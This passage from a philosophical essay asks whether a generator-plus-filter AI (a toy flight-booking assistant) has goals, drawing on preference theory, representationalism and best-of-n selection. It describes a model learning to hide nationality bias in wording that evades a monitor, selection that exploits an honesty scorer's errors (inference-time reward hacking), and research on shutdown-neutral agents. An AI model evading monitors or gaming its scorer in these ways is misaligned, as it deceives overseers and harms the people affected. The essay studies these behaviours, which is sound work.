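In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth's character points out that no argument will convince the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading with each other. A frozen classifier seems to be in the same position. It can't offer a deal, and it keeps rejecting the same changes no matter how much they would raise both scores. The toy generator can't bargain either. If the argument applies here, nothing inside the pair pushes it toward a single utility function, and its gaps will last until somebody changes one of the parts.

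The company could do the merging for them by dropping both vetoes and having the assistant choose the ticket that maximizes commission, in tens of dollars, plus w times the filter's score.

| Weight on the filter's score | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Evening, noon, morning |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Noon, evening, morning |
| Above 2 | Noon, morning, evening |

The merged assistant ranks noon above morning at any weight, because the generator and the filter both do. The rest of its ranking depends on the weight w, which neither part determines. The merged assistant fits the new-objective answer well, but part of its objective comes from the company.

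A developer could also merge them without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers collect preference data by making people choose between alternatives without letting them say that the two aren't comparable. If the company trained one scoring model on such answers, the model would rank morning against evening even though nobody had decided how to weigh travellers against commission. Retraining the generator on what passes the filter could have the same effect.

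### Whether gaps cost anything

Thornley denies that an agent with gaps is under pressure to fill them. Suppose that tomorrow an airline will let travellers booked on the evening flight switch to the noon flight, but not travellers booked on the morning flight. The assistant could move a morning traveller to the evening flight today and then to the noon flight tomorrow. Both parts of the assistant score noon above morning, but the filter rejects the first step, so the traveller stays on the morning flight.

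Wentworth and Lorell would blame the gap. In a reply to their post, Thornley instead blames the veto rule, which looks only one step ahead. An agent that foresaw both changes could take the first without a preference between morning and evening. Thornley calls a rule that allows this the Caprice Rule. It also prevents the opposite mistake, in which an agent gives up noon for evening and then evening for morning. In "There are no coherence theorems", Thornley's policy for such cases is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

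An agent that can't foresee the second change may well miss out, but it won't know that it has, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Only a designer who can foresee more than the agent could have a reason to change them, and Thornley thinks that even a designer may have nothing to gain. Suppose an agent can't rank the egg against the album and picks the egg with probability p. In one situation, picking the egg means missing a better egg, and in another, picking the album means missing a better album. If the two situations are equally likely, the agent misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Giving the agent a firm preference helps only if the designer thinks one situation is more likely than the other.

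Wentworth answered that the real problem is knowing which trades will come. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble. In the ticket example, let r be the probability that the change to noon will be possible tomorrow. Moving a morning traveller to evening then has an average filter score of 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, which is higher than the morning ticket's 2 if r is more than one half. The average commission is higher whatever the value of r.

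This suggests a way to repair the assistant without merging its parts, although Thornley's reply is about single agents, not filters. The company could have the filter score whole plans instead of single changes. The assistant would then move the morning traveller to evening when noon is likely to follow, and still have no preference between morning and evening when it isn't. A filter that only compares the present ticket with the proposed one can't do this.

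*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proved results of this kind for a broad class of agents. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that is not strictly worse than any plan available to it earlier. Agents that follow the rule are both unexploitable and opportunistic, even under uncertainty, and they keep the gaps in their preferences.

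Such an agent can make many choices without starting to behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls that shift trammelling, and uses a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water to illustrate why it needn't happen. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Some trammelling is possible when options appear that the agent had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit to it, and some pairs always remain unranked.

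### What is still in dispute

In the discussion under Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule may only move the completion to the start, when the agent picks a plan. He cares about this because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Such a system should never spend resources to get its off button pressed or to keep it from being pressed, so one that arbitrarily picked an outcome and then defended it would be no use. Petersen agreed that the rule alone isn't enough and said that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements. He also distinguished a single agent with gaps from a group of agents whose disagreement produces the gaps, and named collusion between the members as the main initial obstacle for the group. Collusion is hardly an obstacle with a frozen filter, but it could become a serious one if the company trained the generator and the filter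 on a shared reward.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that rationality requires complete preferences. He objects to Thornley's policy on the grounds that options which are no longer available give an agent no reason to act. If a traveller has already swapped noon for evening and the assistant can now offer morning, the earlier noon option shouldn't affect the assistant's decision, but under Thornley's policy it does. For the ticket assistant, this is partly an engineering question, since the company would have to store each traveller's earlier tickets and pass them to the filter.

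There is no agreement about gambles either. Suppose a coin toss puts the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box gives the same chances of slightly better prizes, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires us to prefer it. But however the coin landed, we would have no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes, so a rival principle permits us not to prefer the left box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. "Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance" shows that if our preferences have enough gaps, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible principle, that we should prefer one gamble to another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second.

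Even if gaps don't leave an agent worse off by its own preferences, they can be bad for the people who use it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this complaint about agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a simple game. The agents collect coins on a grid, and in Thorstad's example they can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. A trained agent chooses each length equally often, however many more coins the longer game offers, so there is no limit to how many it may leave behind. Cullen and colleagues were aware of this. The ticket filter has a similar drawback, since the company gives up $20 whenever it leaves a traveller on the morning flight who could have had an evening seat. The company presumably knew this when it installed the filter.

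## Goals as inner states that cause behaviour

A single network could make exactly the same choices as a generator combined with a filter, but many philosophers think the two systems might have different goals. On their view, to have a goal is to have an inner state that represents some end and drives the system towards it, so we have to look inside the booking assistant to find its goals.

### What the inner state must do

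The best-known version of this view is representationalism, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his three conditions for beliefs and desires. They must be "semantically evaluable", meaning that a belief can be true or false and a desire can be satisfied or not. They must have causal powers. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want to stay dry and expect rain tend to take an umbrella.

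In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states. For example, the belief that flight A has a hidden fee and the desire to spare travellers hidden fees are both about hidden fees, but only the desire sets a goal.

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They disagree about which roles matter. Input-output functionalists hold that anything with the right behaviour has a mind. David Lewis started from the platitudes of everyday psychology and looked for whatever inner states fit them. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from an empirical theory of human cognition, so on their view a system that works very differently from a human may have no desires, however it behaves.

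### Block's lookup machine

The most famous argument for looking inside a system comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could keep up its side of any conversation of that length, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

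Nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He accepts that Martians who processed information quite differently from us might be intelligent, and claims only that at least one kind of processing isn't enough for intelligence.

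Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument seems to apply to goals too. Even if the machine spent the whole hour begging the judge not to switch it off, it would be strange to conclude that it wanted to stay on.

Some critics reject the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, accounts for its lack of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can be sure it lacks intelligence. If scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could turn it into a table that gives the same replies, without anybody composing them. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, so we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original. In his view, people dismiss the machine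 because they think about the simple routine that searches the table instead of the table as a whole.

### Three assistants with the same bookings

We can apply Block's comparison to the booking assistant. Suppose every request lists three flights, each with a commission in whole dollars from 1 to 100 and a note of any hidden fee. The first assistant is the generator with a resampling filter that never makes a mistake. The second is a single model that the company trained on the first assistant's bookings until it gave the same answers without a filter. The third is a lookup table with a row for each possible list. There are 100³ × 2³, or 8 million, possible lists, so this table would fit on a phone, unlike Block's machine. The row for the original route contains three Bs and one C, and the assistant picks one of the four at random.

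All three assistants sell B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25 on that route, and their probabilities match on every other list too, so we can only find a difference by intervening on their internals. The original toy generator has just three fixed probabilities, which makes it little more than a one-row table. Suppose instead that the generator has an inner state for each flight that tracks its commission and makes the generator more likely to propose that flight. If an engineer swapped the states for B and C, the generator would propose B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.3, and the composite would sell C with probability 0.75. If the engineer changed the filter's state so that A no longer counted as having a fee, the composite would sell A with probability 0.6. The table has no state for commissions or fees, so the engineer could only rewrite its rows.

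We can't tell from the bookings what such edits would do to the single model. Training might have given it one score that combines commission and fees. Or it might have produced one mechanism that ranks flights by commission and another that discards flights with fees, in which case the single network would contain both a generator and a filter.

| Theory | Filtered generator | Single model | Lookup table |
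|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Commission from fee-free flights | The same | The same |
| Input-output functionalism | Commission from fee-free flights | The same | The same |
| Functionalism about inner roles | Commission, or commission from fee-free flights if several parts can share a role | Commission from fee-free flights, if its inner states have that role | No goal |
| Representationalism | Commission, in the generator | Whatever end its states represent and pursue | No goal |
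| Psychofunctionalism | Probably no goal | Probably no goal | No goal |

McDermott's argument raises some doubt about the last column. The company could fill the table by running the filtered generator on all 8 million lists, and the table would then be an automatic conversion of a system that perhaps has a goal. A representationalist can reply that the generator's states caused the entries when the table was filled, but cause nothing when a traveller later asks for a flight. Someone who considers the table as a whole might answer that its rows now play the role those states played. The rows produce the same bookings, but no part of the table represents commission across all of them.

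### What the filter represents

According to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, most theories of representation require that an inner state carry information about some feature and that the system use that information. Researchers can test the first condition with a probe, and the second by altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes in a way that makes sense.

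A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that evolution or training can provide the function. Otherwise, if a frog's nerve cells respond to flies and sometimes to bees, we could say that they represent "fly or bee" and are never mistaken. The filter does well by these standards, because its inner state tracks hidden fees and determines its verdict, and the company trained it to catch such fees. If it rejects a harmless offer that says "no service charge", it has misclassified the offer.

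But the filter can represent a hidden fee without wanting anything. The offers it labels as having one are rejected only because the company's software discards them. A fraudulent company could use the same classifier to release only offers with hidden fees, and the assistant would then sell A every time. A consumer group could use it to count dishonest offers without blocking any. Since the same inner state would serve all these purposes, it seems to represent a fact about an offer, as a belief does, rather than a goal.

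We could instead count the rejection rule as part of the filter. The filter is then disposed to keep hidden fees away from travellers. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the enlarged filter arguably fits this definition. Its desire would be very limited, though, since it can only respond to a fee by rejecting the offer.

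The philosopher Patrick Butlin uses stricter definitions, as Millière and Buckner report. He thinks an agent must be able to learn which outputs help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. The filter doesn't qualify as an agent because it learned how to label offers but never learned what its rejections achieve. A generator that the company trained on completed sales might qualify, but it wouldn't necessarily have desires.

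### An argument for the generator's goals alone

If the filter has no goal, there is a fairly simple argument for a version of the constraint answer:

1. A system has a goal only if it contains a state that represents an end and drives action towards it.
2. The generator contains such a state, and the end is commission.
3. The filter's states represent features of offers, and none of them represents an end.
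4. Connecting the two parts adds a rule for handling rejections but no new representation of an end.
5. Because the generator writes every offer, its goal is also the composite's goal.
6. So the composite has the goal of earning commission and no other.

Anyone who judges goals only by how well they predict behaviour will reject the first premise. The second is an empirical claim about a particular generator. The conclusion also depends on the fifth, which is easy to overlook. An employee may want a pay rise without the company wanting to give one, so a part's goal doesn't automatically belong to the whole. Without the fifth premise, the argument would support the no-goal answer, since the generator would have a goal and the composite wouldn't.

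Functionalists are most likely to object to the fourth premise, because several parts can share the causal role of a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which combines a language model, a file of memories and goals in plain English, and a program that passes important lines from the file to the model. One agent's file contained the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. A sentence in a file can't organise a party by itself, and the same language model also ran agents with other goals, so if anything in Smallville wanted the party, it was the combination. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents satisfy all three of Fodor's conditions.

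List's account of causes can support the same objection. He calls a mental state the difference-making cause of an action if the person wouldn't act that way without it and would still do so with it in similar circumstances. For the booking assistant, we can treat the generator's ranking and the filter's rejection of fees as one state. If an engineer changes either half, the bookings change, just as a seller's bookings would if the seller stopped caring about commission or fees. List also attributes agency to the whole system rather than to the hardware that runs it.

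A defender of the argument can point out that the Smallville agent has a sentence about a party, whereas nothing in the booking assistant represents commission from fee-free flights as a goal. The functionalist will reply that the combined state represents that goal because it has the right role. Whether this is right depends on how much the role includes.

If behaviour includes only the final choice, the composite has the combined goal. But people's goals also affect which options they consider. A seller who wanted to earn commission honestly and knew about A's fee would stop preparing offers of A, while the generator keeps proposing it 60% of the time. Even if we treat these proposals as passing thoughts, like the angry replies of the man who counts to ten, a man who sincerely wanted to be kind would also look for something nice to say. The filter only triggers another draw and never makes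 the generator look for a fee-free flight. This seems to be a good reason to deny that the toy composite has the combined goal, but it wouldn't apply to a generator that used the filter's verdicts to search for honest offers.

Someone might also say that the aversion to hidden fees belongs to the company. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant but is no evidence of his own intelligence. Similarly, a filter with a ban list that names only flight A repeats a decision somebody at the company made. A trained filter that catches a fee in a place nobody had thought of does more than repeat a decision. Block grants that if designers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own.

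### Representations and dispositions to act

Whether a real generator satisfies the second premise depends on what goes on inside language models. Beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have each.

They are confident that language models have internal representations, and argue that the models meet five conditions taken from philosophical theories. The internal states must carry information about the world, influence the output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, which in this case is training. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers could identify from the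 model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited that activity as though a square had changed, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question about action is open. Coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this in terms of what they want. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and their behaviour also depends on several rounds of training and on the developer's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

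Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the varied answers all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. They call for experiments to test whether a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes.

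The company could delete any instruction about commission from the booking assistant and see whether the generator still favours flight A. (The models in Wu and colleagues' tests had such an instruction.) If the bias disappears, the text and the model share the goal, as in Smallville. This would weaken the argument that only the generator has goals, because if a separate piece of text can contribute to the generator's goal, there needs to be a reason why the filter can't contribute to the composite's goal. One possible reason is that the generator receives its instructions as input but never receives the filter's verdicts.

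### Searching a model for its goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) looked for evidence of a goal in both the behaviour and the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view. The study used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. Each combination of size and density had 10 grids, and the model attempted each grid 10 times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

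Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance. The model also handled intermediate goals, succeeding in every run where it had to fetch a key to open a door. But it still picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who saw only the runs with useless keys might conclude that the model wanted keys.

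They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The best general probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement may be chance, since there are only four possible moves, but it suggests that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

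Other probes were meant to read the model's plan. They predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for a random guess. They predicted five moves in a row only 7% of the time at best, though random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

These results support the second premise less than they first appear to. A representation of the goal square's location is like a belief about the grid, and the model could have it without trying to reach that square. The evidence that the model uses the representations the probes found is also weak. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the move. Editing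 the representation in Othello-GPT changed its moves, but these experiments haven't yet shown the same causal link.

### Doubts about ascribing goals

Some sceptics think it is a category error to attribute beliefs and desires to a language model. A common argument is that developers train these models to predict the next piece of text, so predicting text is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because the task a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Later training also rewards other things, such as helpful answers.

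*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that ascribing goals to language models is often useful. But nobody knows which drives to start from, whereas we can assume that a dog wants food. Christiano's warning against equating motives with training objectives applies to the obvious candidate, reducing training error. Conversation provides little other evidence. When people's words and actions conflict, we usually trust their actions, but a chatbot's only actions are more statements.

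Looking inside the system may not solve the problem either. Millière and Buckner describe experiments with probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they were probably detecting something that only correlated with truth. A probe for commission could similarly respond to high fares, which usually bring larger commissions, and we would find out only by testing it on cheap flights with large commissions.

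The DeepMind researchers also discuss a case that closely resembles a generator with a filter. Developers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal the bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. The researchers expect it was only a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation. One could test this by telling the model that the monitor is off, or that the second copy will ignore the tone of the summary. The model should then change its wording if it has a plan, but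 not if it has only a habit.

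## How a new objective could arise from the pair

The best candidate so far for a goal that neither part has alone is earning commission from flights without hidden fees. The toy booking assistant's choices fit that goal, but nothing inside it clearly represents the goal, and the constraint answer explains the same bookings about as well. The new-objective answer becomes more plausible if the filter chooses among many proposals, if the two parts share information and standards, if the company built the pair for a joint purpose, or if the generator learns from what the filter accepts.

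### Choosing the best of several proposals

Suppose the company installs a ranking filter that scores flights by how well they suit the traveller. It ranks C above B and B above A, the reverse of the generator's order. The generator makes n proposals for each traveller.

The assistant offers C unless all n proposals are A or B, so the probability of C is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It offers A only if every proposal is A, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. It offers B with the remaining probability, 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ.

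| Proposals | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 5 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| 7 | 3% | 45% | 52% |
| 22 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

With one proposal, the assistant's offers reflect the generator's preference, and with 22 they mostly reflect the filter's. So a ranking filter can override a generator's strong preference, as well as give direction to a generator that proposes flights at random, as in the earlier example. This takes many more proposals when the generator rarely proposes the filter's favourite. If only one proposal in a thousand were C, the company would need 2,302 proposals to offer it 90% of the time.

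Between these extremes, the composite can have a ranking that neither part has. The next table shows the composite's most frequent output on each menu, assuming that the generator keeps the same relative odds (6 to 3 to 1) for the remaining flights when one is missing.

| Proposals | A or B | B or C | A or C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | C | A | B |
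| 5 or 6 | B | C | C | B |
| 7 or more | B | C | C | C |

With two proposals, the composite's choices fit the ranking B, A, C. Its preference for B is new, because the generator ranks A first and the filter ranks C first. With three or four proposals, the composite picks B over A, C over B and A over C, which forms a cycle. With five or six, it picks C over A and C over B when offered only two options, but picks B when offered all three. No sequence of fixed criteria can produce that pattern. With seven or more, its ranking matches the filter's. So whether the pair has a new objective depends on the configured number of proposals, even when the generator and filter stay the same.

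### A compromise between two standards

Developers who select among a model's outputs usually want a high score without moving too far from what the model would normally write. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write this aim as a single objective, which is to make

average score − (1/λ) · D

as large as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance from the generator's habits that appeared earlier as extra bits per booking (here in natural-logarithm units). The number λ sets how much the score counts. If s(x) is the score of flight x, the best policy chooses x with a probability proportional to

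g(x) · e^(λ·s(x)).

The logarithm of this expression is ln g(x) + λ·s(x). The first term is the utility that reproduces the generator's odds, and the second is the filter's score times its weight. The composite then has a utility function that depends on both parts and differs from the utility function of either one alone.

For example, suppose the scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With λ at 0.8, A has a value of 6, B 6.7 and C 5, so the assistant offers A 34% of the time, B 38% and C 28%. A has the highest value if λ is below 0.69, B if λ is between 0.69 and 1.10, and C if λ is above 1.10. The assistant's preferences never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because each flight's value is the same whichever other flights are available.

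This is probably the clearest case for saying that the pair has a new objective, although the developer chooses λ, just as the company had to choose a weight when it merged the two vetoes on ticket changes.

A language model can't follow this policy exactly, because it would have to add up the values of every possible continuation of a text. Developers approximate it by sampling. In "soft best-of-n", the system draws n proposals and picks one at random, with higher-scoring proposals more likely to be picked. Khalaf and colleagues propose a simpler method that draws a random number of proposals and picks the one with the highest score, as in ordinary best-of-n. If the scores are spread evenly, this method diverges from the generator by at most 0.007 more than the ideal policy with the same average score.

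The same formula is the standard objective for training language models on human feedback. A generator with a ranking filter can therefore behave almost exactly like a single model trained to score highly on the filter. If we ascribe goals on the basis of behaviour, and say that the trained model aims to balance a high score against staying close to the generator's usual output, we should say the same of the pair.

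### When the scorer is wrong

So far the filter's scores have been correct. Now suppose the assistant writes its offers in free text, and 5% of the generator's drafts describe a charge in such friendly terms that the filter wrongly gives them its highest honesty scores. With one proposal, the assistant sends such an offer 5% of the time. With n proposals, it sends one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 68% for 22 proposals and more than 99% for 100. At 100 proposals, the pair almost always sends a kind of offer that the generator rarely writes and that the company trained the filter to prevent.

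The effect on quality follows from a short calculation. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n proposals has a score of u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Let an offer's true quality equal its score up to 0.95 and be zero above that. The average quality is then

∫ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du (from 0 to 0.95) = n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

This is 0.45 for one proposal, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.29 for 22, while the average score keeps rising.

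Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it peaks and starts to fall, further selection won't restore it.

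One experiment used 60,000 responses to one prompt and set true quality equal to the filter's score, except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. As the number of proposals grew, quality rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, well-tuned soft selection did about 10% better than plain best-of-n once there were around 50 or more proposals. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common and tries to prevent it without retraining the scorer.

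By Dennett's standard, a composite that selects this strongly wants high scores from its filter. The company never rewarded the generator for high scores, and the filter only assigns them, so neither part has this goal alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the scorer's score and a separate reference scorer's score to measure how far a system exploits its scorer's quirks.

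Bennett's condition that a goal should unify behaviour that nothing simpler unifies may also favour this description. Some overrated offers might have friendly wording, others long lists of benefits or odd currency formats, with nothing in common except the score.

However, the toy pair finds the filter's errors only by chance, and the generator doesn't produce outputs that trigger them any more often after they succeed. A generator that learned from its scores would produce such outputs more and more often, which would be much better evidence that something in the system is pursuing the score.

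### Deciding by generating and selecting

People may also reach decisions by generating and selecting. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, an essay on free will, Dennett starts from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to recognise which are valuable. Dennett suggests that when we face an important decision, a "consideration-generator" produces thoughts about it, partly at random. We dismiss some as irrelevant, weigh the rest and act on the result.

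In Dennett's example, Jones has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations, such as the salaries and the teaching load, and accepts the job at Swarthmore. Then a seventh occurs to her that would have made her choose Chicago. Either decision would have made sense afterwards, but someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could have predicted which one she would make only by also knowing which considerations would come to mind.

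The libertarians in the title believe that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. A standard objection is that an undetermined choice would be random, so nobody could be responsible for it. Dennett puts the chance at the start of deliberation, where it affects what we think of. Chance at the end would be like tossing a coin after making up one's mind. He then concedes that real physical chance isn't needed, because a computer's deterministic random number generator would work equally well.

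He also thinks the arrangement makes engineering sense. People have to act before they can review everything they know, and sampling some considerations and testing them is faster.

Jones's deliberation also has one part that proposes, partly at random, and another that selects, so if she has goals, a composite can't lack them merely because it works this way. But Jones selects using the same beliefs and preferences that guide the rest of her life, whereas the filter applies a standard that the generator doesn't use anywhere. If Jones's supervisor wanted her to go to Chicago and secretly deleted some considerations before she became aware of them, her decision would still follow from those that remained, but we would explain it partly by what the supervisor wanted. The hidden-fee filter seems closer to this supervisor than to Jones's own judgement.

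The two parts may also have different information. A traveller might write that their employer refunds all charges and that only the arrival time matters. An agent with one set of beliefs would then stop counting A's fee against it. In the booking assistant, the generator reads the message, but a filter that sees only the proposed offer keeps rejecting A because of its fee. Showing the filter the whole conversation would remove this mismatch, though the two parts would still favour different things.

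Jones can also weigh a higher salary against a heavier teaching load, while the filter can only score or reject finished proposals. She decides for herself when she has thought enough, but the company decides how many proposals the assistant makes. Dennett believes that decisions like hers contribute to our sense of being responsible.

Dennett's model allows the generator and selector to become more closely integrated. He says moral education can change which considerations are likely to occur to someone, without completely determining them. In a person, then, the standards used for selection can gradually influence what the generator produces, which doesn't happen when an AI generator and its filter are both frozen.

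Putting both jobs in one network doesn't guarantee integration either. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study language models that first answer a question and then, with a different prompt, judge whether an answer is correct. Even leading models may give an answer a high probability and then reject it, an inconsistency the researchers call the generator-validator gap. In their theoretical model, a consistent agent never gives an answer it believes is wrong. A single model that kept proposing A while judging A unacceptable would fail this standard, as the booking assistant does.

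### What the pair is for

Some philosophers look for a system's purpose in its history instead of in how its parts cooperate. On Larry Wright's account, a trait has a purpose if its tendency to produce some effect explains why the trait is there. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) develops a related view, roughly that an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something and it exists because they did it. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners reproduce by pumping blood. An item can also derive a function from whatever made it, if the maker's own function is to achieve something by producing such items. The theory covers tools as well as organs because Millikan thinks human intentions have functions too.

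On this view, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. But if scattered molecules accidentally formed an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function.

The hidden-fee filter's function is therefore to protect travellers, because the company made it to do that. The function of the generator's bias is less clear. If the company trained the generator to earn commission, the bias has that function. If the bias came from sales talk in the training data and nobody wanted it, it may have no function, like the sound of a heartbeat. The pair gets a further function from the company's decision to connect the parts, perhaps to sell profitable flights without hidden fees. Neither part has this function alone, so it has the content that the new-objective answer needs.

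A theory based on history classifies systems differently from one based on inner states. Under the first, a lookup table that the company built for the same job would have the same function as the pair, even though none of its states represents commission or fees. An accidental copy of the pair would have no function, although it would sell exactly the same flights.

#### Functions and goals

A can opener is for opening cans, but it doesn't try to open them. Similarly, Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

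When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. In either case, light is only a cue for the benefit that explains the behaviour.

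The filter also relies on cues. The company built it to protect travellers, but it responds to whatever signs of a fee it learned from its examples. If flight D's fee is hidden somewhere unfamiliar, the filter may let the flight through. The pair would then fail to do what it is for, and nobody could have predicted that failure from the pair's function.

The designer's purpose also doesn't by itself show that the pair has a goal. A gardener who keeps the flowers and cuts the weeds has a purpose for the garden, but the garden itself has no such goal, and weeds take over when the gardener leaves. One way to distinguish a goal of the pair from the designer's purpose is to see what happens when the designer does nothing. If B's airline adds a hidden fee and the filter catches it, the pair switches to C without anyone at the company noticing. If the company changes its definition of a hidden fee,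 the pair carries on as before until someone retrains the filter. The first case is some evidence that the pair has a goal, while in the second the pair follows the company's purpose only because the company keeps adjusting it.

#### Purposes from regulation

The gardener example comes from *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* (González de Prado and Saborido, 2023), which uses it to illustrate selection. The paper argues that natural selection isn't the only kind of selection that creates purposes in living things, because an organism's own regulatory mechanisms also encourage some of its behaviour and suppress the rest, which gives the encouraged behaviour a purpose.

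One of their examples works much like a resampling filter. The bacterium *E. coli* either swims straight ahead or tumbles. It keeps swimming as long as the concentration of a nutrient rises. When the concentration falls, a regulatory mechanism makes it tumble and set off in a new random direction. On their account, the purpose of its movements is to reach higher concentrations of the nutrient, because the mechanism continues the movements that do so and interrupts the others.

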